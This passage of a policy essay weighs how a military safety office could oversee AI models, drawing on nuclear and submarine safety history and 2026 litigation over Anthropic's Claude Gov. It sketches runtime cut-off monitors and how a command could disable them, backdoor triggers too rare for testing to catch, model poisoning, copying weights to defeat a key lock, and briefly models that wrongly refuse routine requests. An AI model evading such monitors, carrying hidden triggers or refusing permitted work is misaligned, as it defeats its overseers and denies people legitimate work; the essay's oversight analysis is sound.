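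Even on reliability, the Navy had an easier task, because the people who might be tempted to cut corners share the danger. The captain is aboard the submarine, and designers and senior managers routinely join sea trials. In the earlier illustration of Feaver's model, their gain from ignoring a restriction is therefore close to zero, and almost any monitoring is enough. An AI model that picks the wrong target kills other people, usually far from the command that relied on it. Engineers who worked on nuclear weapon safety met more resistance, because a device that prevents an accidental explosion might also prevent an intended one.

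Commanders want accurate weapons and don't want to kill civilians or their own troops, as supporters of a safety body can point out. But a commander may reasonably want to use a flawed model if exhausted soldiers would make more mistakes. An AI safety body would constantly have to weigh a flawed system against a worse alternative, which SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, rarely has to do.

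The analogy is also weak because engineers understand pipes and reactors much better than they understand language models. Naval Reactors relies mainly on engineering analysis and physical tests to predict how a plant will behave. If a joint fails at a certain pressure, similar joints will probably fail there too, but a language model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when the wording changes slightly.

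The Navy also began with an incomplete understanding of submarine safety. It never established exactly why Thresher sank, and it changed the SUBSAFE criteria 37 times in the first 11 years. It learned much of what it now knows through an organisation that collected reports of defects and revised its rules. An AI safety body could begin with crude rules and improve them, if lessons from one model still apply to the next.

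Another danger is that the safety office borrows its definition of "safe" from AI developers. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have replaced established safety methods with ill-defined ones, which favour quick military adoption and lower the threshold for acceptable risk. This is a harsh reading of the field, since some traditional methods suit language models badly. But an office that relied on the developers' definition could have very little to enforce, even with all of Rickover's powers.

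### Certifying a model that changes every few months

Job protection would carry over to AI most easily because it doesn't depend on the technology. Congress could give the head of an AI safety office a fixed term and require two officials to agree to any early removal. It would have to write these protections into statute, because the board that Hegseth created can waive any requirement that isn't there. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar, a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or expanding what a system may do. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage.

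That proposal concerns a project in which the government develops the AI itself, but the Department buys its models. The difference matters a great deal because an AI safety office would receive a finished model from a company and see little of how it was made, unless contracts gave it the developer's test results and a description of what had changed since the last version. Naval Reactors sees much more. When the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal safety watchdog, listed the traits of Naval Reactors worth copying in 2003, the first was its total responsibility for every plant from design to decommissioning. Its director supervises the laboratories that design the reactors.

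An AI safety office would also need many specialists. In 2003 Naval Reactors had about 300 engineers at headquarters and another 240 people in the field to oversee 103 reactors, and could call on laboratories that employed about 5,500. Houston told the Senate that even his program finds it increasingly hard to attract and keep skilled staff. An AI safety office would compete with the developers for these specialists. The Pentagon's existing test offices could supply some of them.

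Speed is the harder problem. Naval Reactors had developed 27 plant designs by 2003, about one every two years, and it avoids changing a design unless the benefit is clear. The Department wants new AI models in use within 30 days of their release.

To be 95 percent confident that a model makes a disastrous error less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without one. If a person takes two minutes to judge each answer, that is 1,000 hours of work, or twelve or thirteen working days for a team of ten. The team could test one task within the 30 days, but ten tasks would take about six months. By then the developer may well have released another model, and testing would have to start again. The trials would also have to resemble real operations, which is difficult to arrange before a war has begun.

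A narrow boundary like SUBSAFE's could ease some of these problems. The Navy applies the SUBSAFE standard only to the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. A safety office could similarly certify only a few uses of a model, such as proposing targets or controlling a weapon, and exempt others, such as drafting memos. A new model would have to be certified before it replaced the old one in any use that was not exempt. The Department could then meet its 30-day goal for most purposes. The difficulty would be stopping people from gradually extending exempt uses into ones that need certification, for example when a commander starts to base strikes on a model approved only for summarising reports.

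Certification that expires unless renewed would also help, because a dangerous use would again stop by default if no one acted. Under the Department's present rules, an official has to act to revoke an authorization that is still current. If approval for a dangerous use lapsed after a few months without fresh evidence, the command would have to make the case for continuing.

A system similar to the automatic destruct system could halt a model already in use. Suppose the safety office mixes 200 questions with known answers into a model's work each day. The model normally gets 2 percent of them wrong, and the system switches to a tested spare if the model gets ten or more wrong in a day. If the error rate stayed at 2 percent, a false alarm would occur about once every four and a half months. If it tripled to 6 percent, the chance of a switch would be about 77 percent on the first day and about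 95 percent within two days. The commander would have accepted the threshold beforehand, so nobody would have to overrule the commander in the middle of an operation.

Such a cut-off catches only the errors its questions test for. It would detect a model that had started to misread vehicle types, but could easily miss one that had started to treat a new kind of refugee convoy as an enemy column. It also has to run on the military's own networks, where the people with the access and motive to switch it off would often work for the command.

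## The view that operational commands will take over any safety authority

People who hold the fourth view would expect a command to disable such a cut-off sooner or later, though many of them may dislike what they predict. They argue that safety authority gradually passes to whoever runs the system day to day, partly because the experts need those people's cooperation to learn anything. A command can gain authority without anyone defying an order, by taking years to answer a letter, training its own technicians, or guarding the storage site.

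American nuclear weapons are a good test of this prediction. Scientists and engineers have tried to limit them since 1945, the military has depended on them for almost as long, and the government has declassified much of the record.

### Warnings that nobody had to obey

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago wrote to the secretary of war to advise against a surprise attack on Japan. They wanted to demonstrate the atomic bomb first, and warned that a surprise attack would mean "a flying start toward an unlimited armaments race" (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*).

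The scientists could only advise, and their advice had to pass through other people. According to Atomic Archive's *The Franck Report and Its Critics*, their link to policymakers was the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy. The panel's four members, Arthur Compton, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on June 16 that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The secretary of war therefore had the support of eminent scientists whether or not he chose direct military use.

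In July, Leo Szilard, who was one of the seven, signed a petition to President Truman with 69 colleagues. They asked him not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition went through the Army, and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, held it until August 1. Truman had not seen it when the first bomb fell on Hiroshima five days later. The public could not read the Chicago scientists' June warning until May 1946, after Manhattan Project officials had required eight changes to it.

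The Chicago laboratory had also lost its strong position by completing its main work. An essay called *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that once the laboratory had shown how to run a chain reaction and make plutonium, the main effort moved elsewhere, which gave the Chicago scientists time for second thoughts. By then the project could finish the bomb without them, so they could not have stopped it by resigning.

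Four years later, scientists much closer to power had no more success. In October 1949 the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee was the official scientific adviser to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had taken over the Manhattan Project. Its members doubted that the existing design would work and objected morally to a weapon suited mainly to destroying cities. In January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead. Stanislaw Ulam and Edward Teller found a design that would work in 1951, which removed the technical objection and left only the moral one, on which the scientists had no special authority.

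Oppenheimer's opposition to the hydrogen bomb later contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The AEC suspended the clearance in December 1953 and revoked it in June 1954, a day before his contract as a consultant was due to expire. The board that heard the case counted his lack of enthusiasm for the bomb against him, although the commissioners based their final decision on his character and associations. The energy secretary annulled that decision in December 2022. Since nobody can work on a secret weapon without a clearance, other scientists could conclude that similar opposition might end their own weapons work.

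These two cases support the fourth view less than their fame suggests, because no operational command took over in either. A president made both decisions, and a civilian agency punished Oppenheimer. Franck and his colleagues had accepted the limits of their position, writing in the *Franck Report* that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". The cases do show how little an adviser can do once the decision-maker has other advisers to choose from.

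### Sixteen days at Bikini

Operation Crossroads, in the summer of 1946, is a clearer contest between an expert and a commander. The Navy exploded two atomic bombs among surplus warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific to find out how well ships would survive. Academic.ru's *Operation Crossroads*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes an assistant secretary of war who thought the public saw "the future of the Navy" as at stake. The Army had wanted Groves to direct the tests, but an admiral, William Blandy, got the job.

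The second bomb, on July 25, went off underwater and drenched the target ships in radioactive spray. Sailors then went aboard to wash and salvage them. At first, radiation monitors could allow only a few minutes' work on some ships. Colonel Stafford Warren, Blandy's radiation safety adviser, warned him that the ships were "extensively contaminated with dangerous amounts of radioactivity" (quoted by the National Security Archive) and that nobody could clean them quickly without serious exposure. Blandy stopped the work at Bikini on August 10, after many people had been in contact with radioactive material.

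Warren had his own monitors and good measurements, but no power to order a crew off a ship. He eventually persuaded Admiral Blandy with his staff's discovery of plutonium, which the ships' Geiger counters could not detect, and by showing him a photographic plate exposed by the radiation from a lagoon fish.

Supporters of the fourth view can cite the sixteen days, though opponents can reply that the admiral did stop, against his service's interest, once he could see the danger for himself. Radiation had been easy to discount because it was invisible and its victims did not fall ill at once. An AI model's mistakes can be just as hard to see, so a safety office that wants to halt a model may need evidence as vivid as Warren's fish, such as a recorded case in which the model mistook an ambulance for a missile launcher.

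For the next series of tests, in 1948, the planners gave radiation safety its own command. They considered this an improvement on Crossroads, but the commander still did not make safety policy.

### How the military gained custody of the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the AEC more than an advisory role. The commission owned all American nuclear weapons and kept them in its custody unless the president directed otherwise, but by 1967 it held none. The Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) traces the change almost step by step, though censors have removed many of its figures.

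The armed services asked for custody of the weapons at once. In 1948 General Kenneth Nichols, who led the military's atomic weapons organisation, argued that there was "room for failure" wherever two authorities controlled one function, and that soldiers had to handle a weapon before they could trust it. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the bombs were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the experts who inspected them also learned how to improve them. Truman sided with the AEC that July. His reasons included public policy, the link between custody and research, and the efficiency of existing arrangements.

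Truman's refusal did not stop the services from working to remove Bradbury's objection. Their chiefs ordered them to train enough people to take over all the weapons if the president ever agreed. By 1950 military technicians were inspecting and maintaining the stockpile under AEC supervision. At one storage site, Baker, the AEC had eleven employees and the military had about 500, including about 200 guards. The AEC lacked the staff to do the work itself and had no plan to hire them. It still had formal custody, but it could hardly have moved a bomb without the military's help.

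Transfers then followed each new crisis or new kind of weapon.

| Date of order | What the president transferred to military custody |
|---|---|
| June 1950 | 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear parts, for training |
| Summer 1950 | More such assemblies, for Britain, Guam and aircraft carriers |
| April 1951 | A small number of nuclear components, for Guam |
| June 1953 | Enough nuclear components for about half the assemblies the military held |
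| February 1959 | All weapons at military bases and on ships, bringing the military's share to about 82 percent |
| February 1967 | The remainder, which had shrunk to about 6 percent |

The AEC was also trying to keep custody of the weapons while the total stockpile grew from 13 in 1947 to 12,305 in 1959.

The transfer of nuclear components in April 1951 shows that a legal right may be of little use to someone who hears about a decision late. Gordon Dean, the AEC's chairman, somehow found out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for the components and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to agree when he saw Dean on April 6. *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, calls the transfer "a break in civilian custody". One AEC official already thought the commission's custody was "an empty concept".

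In 1955, President Eisenhower let the military disperse its most powerful weapons, those above 600 kilotons, but kept them in the custody of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC therefore had to post civilian custodians at bomber bases and on ships at sea. The Department of Defense objected that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, might reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the two agencies agreed to appoint the commanding officers of the bases and ships as the AEC's custodians. A ship's captain was then responsible to the AEC for preventing unauthorised use of the weapons, including by himself, while still answering to the Navy in all his other duties.

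By the end of the Atomic Energy Commission's custody of nuclear weapons, warheads were already mounted on missiles in silos and submarines, and the time for a decision had fallen from hours to minutes. A separate custodian would have been an obstacle. In July 1966 the commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up custody of the remaining weapons, which would save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year.

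Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, traces all this to many small decisions, which he attributes to the Soviet threat, to AEC commissioners who fought less hard than the first chairman, David Lilienthal, and to weapons whose nuclear parts were harder to remove. He adds that designers could have kept those parts removable if civilian custody had been the government's main concern, so the technology was partly a result of the change it helped to bring about. The same could happen with AI. An integrator that builds a model so deeply into a command system that nobody can remove it has partly decided who may halt it.

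This case is the strongest evidence for the fourth view, because a civilian agency had a statute, a budget and physical possession of the weapons and still lost control. But every transfer needed a president's order. Elected civilians chose to trust the military, and they kept the formal power to decide on nuclear use, although Eisenhower delegated some of it in advance for air defence and certain other emergencies. The government also took some authority back from field commanders. From 1956 a senior field commander could trigger the transfer of all the AEC's remaining weapons by declaring a defence emergency, but in March 1960 the government changed the rule so that only the Joint Chiefs or someone above them could order the transfer.

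The AEC also weakened its own position by basing its case on technical competence. Bradbury's claim that soldiers could not maintain the bombs was true in 1948 but out of date by 1950. AI developers who want a say because they understand their models best may lose that argument in the same way once the military has trained enough of its own people.

### Sandia's campaign to fix weapons already in service

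Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, had the narrower aim of stopping the weapons from exploding by accident. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed in North Carolina in 1961, Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. In the North Carolina crash, a single switch prevented a full nuclear explosion.

Starting in 1968, Sandia's engineers studied what fire, crushing and lightning do to a weapon's circuits. They found, for example, that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity. They then designed a system with three protections. The weapon arms only on a signal with a pattern that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. If a fire grows hot enough to threaten the barriers, other essential parts fail first, so the weapon no longer works.

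Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and required the system in every new design. He and a colleague, Bill Stevens, refused to sign the release of new weapons that lacked it. The first bombs with the system entered service in 1976.

The military effectively owned the weapons already in service. In November 1974, largely at Peurifoy's urging, Sandia vice president Glenn Fowler sent the AEC a letter that questioned the safety of the bombs and missiles carried by aircraft and recommended fixing or retiring many of them. The main response was a joint study of the whole stockpile in 1975 and 1976. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) praises the study highly because the services chose its members for technical skill and everyone used the same definition of modern safety. Stevens took part in the campaign and is therefore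 partisan, but he credits his opponents when he thinks they earned it.

Good analysis did not lead to quick repairs. A later plan for improving the stockpile left out the W69, the warhead of a short-range missile that bombers carried on alert, because the Air Force was still studying it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces that plan beside a letter from about 1981, in which Sandia explained why work on another old warhead, the Army's W31, had not begun. The Army and the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, had disagreed about the changes. By the time they agreed, Sandia's engineers were busy with other projects.

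Meanwhile, the safety experts were losing influence. Stevens describes a system of "dual-agency judgment", in which the military and the civilian weapons agency each had to be satisfied that a weapon was safe. He thinks it began to decay in the late 1970s. In 1977 the Pentagon's senior nuclear official, Don Cotter, cut his nuclear safety staff from three officers to one, of lower rank, to save money. The Army's representative openly denied that the Energy Department had any legitimate say over weapons in military hands. When the Army developed the Pershing II missile, its safety committee split what should have been one initial study into five, and so got the design approved piece by piece over six years. Stevens found retirements, cost-cutting and lower rank for people who worked on safety, but no sign of a conspiracy.

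Sandia's engineers kept giving briefings. Stan Spray, who ran the tests, showed audiences the burned circuit boards, and Stevens estimates that about 5,000 people had seen the presentation by 1990. In 1988 a review led by Gordon Moe, a former White House adviser, used the W69 as its example of bad management. Senator John Glenn heard Peurifoy's case on a visit to Sandia in 1989 and took it to the energy secretary. The Washington Post published the story in the spring of 1990. That June, more than fifteen years after Fowler's letter, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers. In December, *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990), a review for the House Armed Services Committee, reported that officials had acted to reduce the risk of accidents that might scatter plutonium "or even generate a nuclear yield". It recommended modern safety features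 throughout the stockpile.

Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, thought that history like this showed that the nuclear program as a whole ["went rogue"], a phrase he used in a review of Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents (Blair, 2014). That is too simple for the Sandia case. Some of the strongest early opposition came from Sandia's other vice presidents, who feared that asking for repairs would amount to admitting that the laboratory had been wrong for years. The experts may also have won partly because a halt had become easier to accept. By 1990 the Cold War was ending and the Air Force needed the missiles less. According to the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, retirements later resolved much of what had worried Drell's panel.

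The comparison between new and old weapons is more informative. With the same evidence, the same engineers changed new designs within about three years but needed more than fifteen to get the W69 off alert. A new weapon could not enter service without their approval, but one already in service stayed there by default. Experts may have more influence over AI, because a bomb can stay in service for thirty years, whereas the Department wants to replace its models every few months. An office that controlled only new models could therefore soon affect most of those in use, unless commands were allowed to keep their old models for as long as they liked.

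### Locks whose code everyone knew

Another way to keep control of a weapon is to lock it. In 1960, members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy worried about American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe. US law required American custody, and an American soldier guarded each aircraft, but Representative Chet Holifield argued that custody ended "after the wheels are up". Engineers were developing a better safeguard, the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming the weapon. Officers showed little interest at first, and Jack Howard, a Sandia executive, recalled a typical reply that it was an interesting solution without a problem to go with it. President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons in NATO countries in 1962.

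The locks are evidence against the fourth view, because they gave civilian leaders back some of the control they had lost with custody, and they work even in a bunker where no civilian is present. But a lock stops only people who do not have the code, and in one important force everyone may have had it.

Robert McNamara, defense secretary for most of the 1960s, told Blair that he had believed the locks on Minuteman, the main American land-based missile, were working safeguards (Blair 2004, *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*). According to Blair, as quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had "quietly decided to set the 'locks' to all zeros". Crews following the launch checklist had to make sure that nobody had dialled in any other number. Blair thought the command worried less about an unauthorised launch than about a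 lock that might delay an authorised one.

The Air Force later told Congress that crews had never used a code of eight zeros "to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied that before 1977 the missiles would not accept the command unless crews set a panel in the launch centre to eight zeros before turning their keys. Blair was a launch officer in the early 1970s, according to the National Park Service, so he was describing his own job. But he was recalling it decades later, and the Air Force has the records. The dispute is unresolved, so a case for the fourth view should not depend on it.

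If Blair was right, though, this was the most complete takeover of all, because the people the lock was meant to restrain had made it useless without breaking it, while the defense secretary believed it worked. It would have taken about a decade to correct. Whoever designs a cut-off for a military AI model therefore has to decide who sets its threshold and how anyone outside the command would find out that it had changed.

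### Why authority drifts

A safety authority loses power mainly because it depends on the operational command. The AEC relied on military technicians and guards, and Sandia's engineers could not repair a bomb on an Air Force base without the Air Force. Sandia also relied on the military's goodwill for information. While the joint safety study was under way in 1975, the Joint Chiefs ran their own study of the stockpile. A Sandia engineer worked on it full time by invitation, but the Joint Chiefs did not give Sandia the results.

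Secrecy kept disputes among people who had already taken sides. Szilard could not publish his petition, and Peurifoy obeyed the secrecy rules for years, which he later regretted. Thousands of officials received classified briefings over fifteen years, but the bombers' loads changed little. Cheney acted within weeks of the newspaper stories, though they were not the only reason, because the energy secretary had already raised the matter with him. Still, outsiders such as Glenn and the reporters had an advantage over the engineers because they did not work for anyone in the dispute and officials had to answer them.

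Urgency worked differently, by changing what civilians wanted. Truman refused to transfer the bombs to the military during the Berlin crisis of 1948 but agreed during the Korean War. As the warning time for an attack shrank, it became harder to defend a custodian who might cause delay. A command that used a model for missile defense would have the same argument.

The removal of dissenters may be the least important of the causes, though it is the most dramatic. Of the people in these cases, only Oppenheimer lost his position because of a formal decision against him. Fowler took abuse over his letter, according to Peurifoy. Peurifoy received a poor performance rating in 1989, but by then he had risen to vice president. Sandia's side lost more through retirements and unfilled posts, which a rule against dismissal would not have prevented.

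### When the experts won

The same records contain little-known victories. In 1974 an Air Force colonel, Marvin Sullivan, proposed relaxing the limit on how much plutonium one aircraft could carry in nuclear weapons. He argued that fewer flights would mean fewer crashes and would save about $18 million a year. Experts from the weapons laboratories objected that a crash would be worse.

Both sides had a point. Suppose, for example, that the military has to move 100 weapons. It needs 20 flights if each aircraft carries five weapons, but only five flights if each carries 20. If every flight is equally likely to crash, the expected number of weapons involved in crashes is the same either way, but with the larger load a crash is about a quarter as likely and involves four times as many weapons. The choice depends on how much worse one large accident would be than four small ones. According to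 Stevens, the chairman of the Pentagon's nuclear liaison committee reportedly shelved the proposal. The civilian weapons agency went further and stopped flying such weapons on its own aircraft, which it could do without anyone else's consent.

The laboratories also stayed outside the Department of Defense after a 1974 law required the government to consider moving the whole nuclear weapons program there. Stevens and a colleague from the Livermore laboratory wrote a paper on why two agencies should judge safety, and Stevens says it provided the telling argument against the move. Even after 1967, the Energy Department still legally owned the weapons held by the military (Defense Nuclear Agency, 1986). Ownership did not get the old bombs repaired, but it gave Sandia's engineers a reason to take part in discussions about the weapons.

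These cases can show how commands take over safety authority but not how often they do, because nobody has counted the disputes. Historians write books about Oppenheimer and the near-disaster in North Carolina, but very few people have heard of Colonel Sullivan's plutonium limit. If engineers had quietly won 95 of every 100 such disputes, a collection of the five defeats would look much like this one. The successful cases are no more representative, since Naval Reactors, SUBSAFE and range safety are well known because they lasted.

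With that reservation, comparing the two groups gives evidence against the fourth view's claim that commands will take over any safety authority. It also adds to the case against relying on legal protection alone, since the AEC had a statute and commissioners with fixed terms and still lost custody. The groups differ most clearly in whether the experts controlled a physical step that the command could not take without them. Explaining the outcomes by this difference is partly circular, since losing authority often means losing control of such a step, as it did for the AEC. Sandia's two records do not have this problem, because the people, the period and the evidence were the same in both and only the step differed.

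Sandia's successes, like those of the Navy's safety bodies, involved reliability limits rather than use limits.

| Case | Legal basis | Tenure | Access to information | Physical step controlled | Type of limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | None | None | Partial | None | Use | Overruled |
| Warren at Crossroads, 1946 | Commander's appointment | One operation | Own monitors | None | Danger to crews | Prevailed after 16 days |
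| AEC custody, 1946–67 | Statute | Fixed terms | Increasingly through the military | Custody, until transferred | Use | Lost |
| Hydrogen bomb advisers, 1949–54 | Statute | Fixed terms | Full | None | Reliability and use | Overruled |
| Minuteman locks, to 1977 | Civilian orders | None | Poor | Lock, with a code the command chose | Use | Lost, if Blair is right |
| Sandia, weapons in service, 1974–90 | Agency agreements | Career staff | Good test data | None | Reliability | Prevailed after 15 years |
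| Sandia, new weapons, from 1973 | Agency agreements | Career staff | Full | Release of the design | Reliability | Kept |
| Naval Reactors | Order protected by statute | Eight years | Own staff on site | Reactor start-up | Reliability | Kept |
| SUBSAFE | Navy manual and contracts | No fixed term | Own audits | Certification to dive | Reliability | Kept |
| Range safety | Service instructions | No fixed term | Own tracking | Launch approval and destruct command | Reliability | Kept |

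## Who can see, stop or change a model after it is delivered

A military cannot get a new model unless its developer releases it. The four views rest on different assumptions about what else the developer controls. Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations is much more alarming if the company can switch Claude off, and the case for developers' limits is much stronger if developers can tell when someone breaks them. The lawsuits of 2026 produced detailed evidence on whether developers can do either.

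### What Anthropic can do to Claude Gov

The Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. In its August order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Department has deployed it. The deployed model is static, meaning its weights don't change with use. A software company can usually patch an installed program, but to change Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model and the Department has to install it in place of the old one.

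Anthropic does not see the Department's prompts and cannot watch the model, so it cannot check whether the Department follows the usage policy. Anthropic also said in its April brief to the D.C. Circuit that it cannot operate or read any monitoring on these systems, and that it has "no back door or remote kill switch".

This leaves Anthropic with only the power to advise, the weakest of the five. If its researchers found that a deployed Claude model often misread a common map symbol, they could warn the Department and offer a better model, but they could not recall the old one.

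The evidence for this comes mainly from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The company had a strong interest in appearing powerless, because the Department had accused it of being able to interfere with operations. But the government had just as much reason to contradict Ramasamy, and it gave the California court no evidence against his account. It even relied on his description of how the Department tests models. In the D.C. Circuit case, however, Michael filed a declaration that listed ways Anthropic could affect its models after delivery and mentioned security-cleared Anthropic engineers. The company replied that these engineers could reach a deployed model only with the Department's permission and under its supervision.

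The government's account changed within weeks. On March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He repeated the warning in a declaration on March 17, but his next declaration, on March 24, discussed only the risk in new versions. Government lawyers later wrote that Anthropic's real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

Michael had also warned that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. A static model cannot drift in this way, but it can still become less accurate as the world changes, for example when an enemy starts using a missile launcher that did not exist when the developer trained the model.

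### Control through the next model

In April the D.C. Circuit asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after it delivered them "or updates to them". Judge Katsas returned to updates at the May hearing, saying it didn't matter whether the judges considered the model in use or the one the military would need three months later, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

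A developer decides what data to train its next model on, which requests to teach it to refuse, and whether to make a military version. The military can respond by keeping the model it has or buying one from someone else, so the developer's influence depends on how much better its next model is than those alternatives.

Suppose a command's present model makes errors in 8 percent of cases and the developer's next model would make them in 4 percent. If the developer refuses to sell the new model and no other supplier exists, the command's error rate will be four percentage points higher than it would have been with that model. If a rival offers a model with a 5 percent error rate, the difference is only one point.

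Until May 2026, Anthropic was the only frontier developer on the Department's most highly classified networks, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). By September, Michael was telling reporters that users of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, as Vincent reported. Michael had a strong incentive to say this, but the Department clearly had alternatives to Anthropic by then.

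Anthropic still had some influence, however. In April, a month after the designation, it announced a new model called Mythos and offered it for defensive cybersecurity. The District Court cited news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, had begun to deploy it. Anthropic's lead in one important skill was apparently enough to win back part of the Department while the government was still defending the blacklisting in court.

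Releasing new versions is a slow way to control safety, and it does not fix a fault in the model that a command is using today. A developer can correct the fault in its next model, but the Department must then also accept that model's other changes, including faults that nobody has found yet.

A dishonest developer could use the same route to do harm. The government's lawyers eventually based their argument on "model poisoning", the deliberate corruption of a new version. The District Court answered that many other suppliers of defence software could also try to slip unwanted functions into an update. This was a good reason not to single out Anthropic, but it also means any such supplier poses the same danger. The two courts reached opposite legal conclusions about Anthropic, but neither changes what a developer can physically do.

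### What testing before delivery can reveal

The Department guards against bad new versions by testing them first. Static weights help because soldiers will use the same model that the testers examined. If a developer runs the model as a service and keeps adjusting it, the test results may no longer apply to the model in use.

The Department already tests each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real work, which is a good way to find common problems. If a model wrongly refuses one typical request in a hundred, a test with 500 typical requests has more than a 99 percent chance of revealing the problem. Such tests would probably have caught the refusals that troubled the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025.

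Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose a hostile developer trained a model to give false coordinates whenever a certain phrase appeared, and the phrase occurs in one of every million realistic prompts. A test with 30,000 prompts would have about a 3 percent chance of including it. The Department's tests alone are therefore not enough to dismiss Michael's fear of hidden "backdoors". But the government never explained in the official record why its tests would be inadequate, and Claude's replacements could hide a backdoor just as easily.

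Success at one task is also weak evidence of success at another. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, in which frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. Asked about things that do not exist, some models invented an answer up to 94 percent of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025 and newer models may do better, but with a range this wide, relying on a general score is risky. A model that summarises intelligence reports well may still be poor at recalling what a particular building is used for.

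Tests of the model alone also leave out the people who use it. Kane and Chaudhry warn of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, which they think is worse when a model gives fluent recommendations with precise coordinates. Suppose 4 percent of a model's proposed targets are wrong, and reviewers catch three quarters of the errors when they have ten minutes for each target but only a quarter when they have one minute. Out of 1,000 proposals, 10 wrong targets would get past the slower reviewers and 30 past the faster ones. The model would have the same test score in both cases. To measure the difference, the Department would have to test the model and its users together, at the speed of a real operation.

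All this takes people, and Kane and Chaudhry say the Department did not add evaluation staff or facilities to match its eight agreements of May. Some of the eight suppliers mainly provide computing, but if five each released a new model every three months, the testers would face 20 evaluations a year instead of four, or one every two to three weeks.

### Three ways to host a model

Faults that testers miss will appear only in use, so it matters who can monitor the model then and who can step in. This depends on where the model runs. Anthropic delivered its weights for others to run in secure clouds, while OpenAI says it supplies a service with its own filters. OpenAI agreed to this arrangement on the day the Department broke with Anthropic and soon had to amend the terms, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A military could also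 use an open model, whose weights anyone can download, or do its own tuning of a model on military data.

| | Weights delivered to a government cloud | Service the developer runs | Open model, or one the military tunes itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see how people use it | The Department, and an integrator if its system keeps the records | The developer too, if the contract and secrecy rules allow | The Department |
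| Who can block a request | The Department, with its own filters; the developer only through refusals it trained in beforehand | The developer, with filters it can change at any time, and the Department | The Department, which can also train the developer's refusals away |
| Who can halt the model | The Department, the cloud provider or the integrator | Any of these, and the developer | The Department, or whoever runs the computers for it |
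| Who can restore it after a halt | Anyone with a stored copy and access to the computers | The developer must agree | Anyone with a copy |
| How a fault gets corrected | The developer trains a new model and the Department tests it | The developer changes a filter or the model, perhaps the same day | The Department retrains the model, or waits for a new one |

Whether a halt lasts depends on who can restore the model. An official who stops a delivered model must rely on others not to restart it, because a stored copy works as well as the original. If the developer runs the model as a service, it can keep the model off even if a commander objects. Of the three arrangements, this one comes closest to giving a company the veto that Hegseth described, and it is also the best for correcting a dangerous fault quickly.

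The developer has less control over a classified service than appears in the table, because that control lasts only while both sides want the arrangement to continue. The service has to run on a network that the government controls, and the people who manage it need security clearances. The Department could revoke those clearances or cut the connection. The developer would then no longer be able to see the model, and the Department would lose the service unless it also had the weights.

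An open or military-tuned model frees the armed forces from any supplier's refusals but leaves them to find every fault themselves. When the Department trains a model further, the developer's published test results no longer apply to the model in use, and no outside customer has the same version, so none can report problems with it. Vincent mentions early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models on the Department's systems. The risk of missing a fault is smaller if the developer does the tuning, because it can compare the tuned model with the original.

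A lock could give someone other than the operator a lasting power to stop a delivered model. The supplier would encrypt the weights, and the computers would need a new key every month to load them. A safety office could hold the keys, much as civilian leaders were meant to control the codes for nuclear weapons. The office would have to persuade the Department to accept the lock, and an expert with full control of the computers might get around it by copying the weights while the model was running. Commanders would also object, as Strategic Air Command reportedly did to the locks on its own weapons, that a missing code might delay a legitimate use.

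### Removing Claude during a war

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months. The order unintentionally made it possible to compare places where Claude was a separate tool with places where it was part of a larger system.

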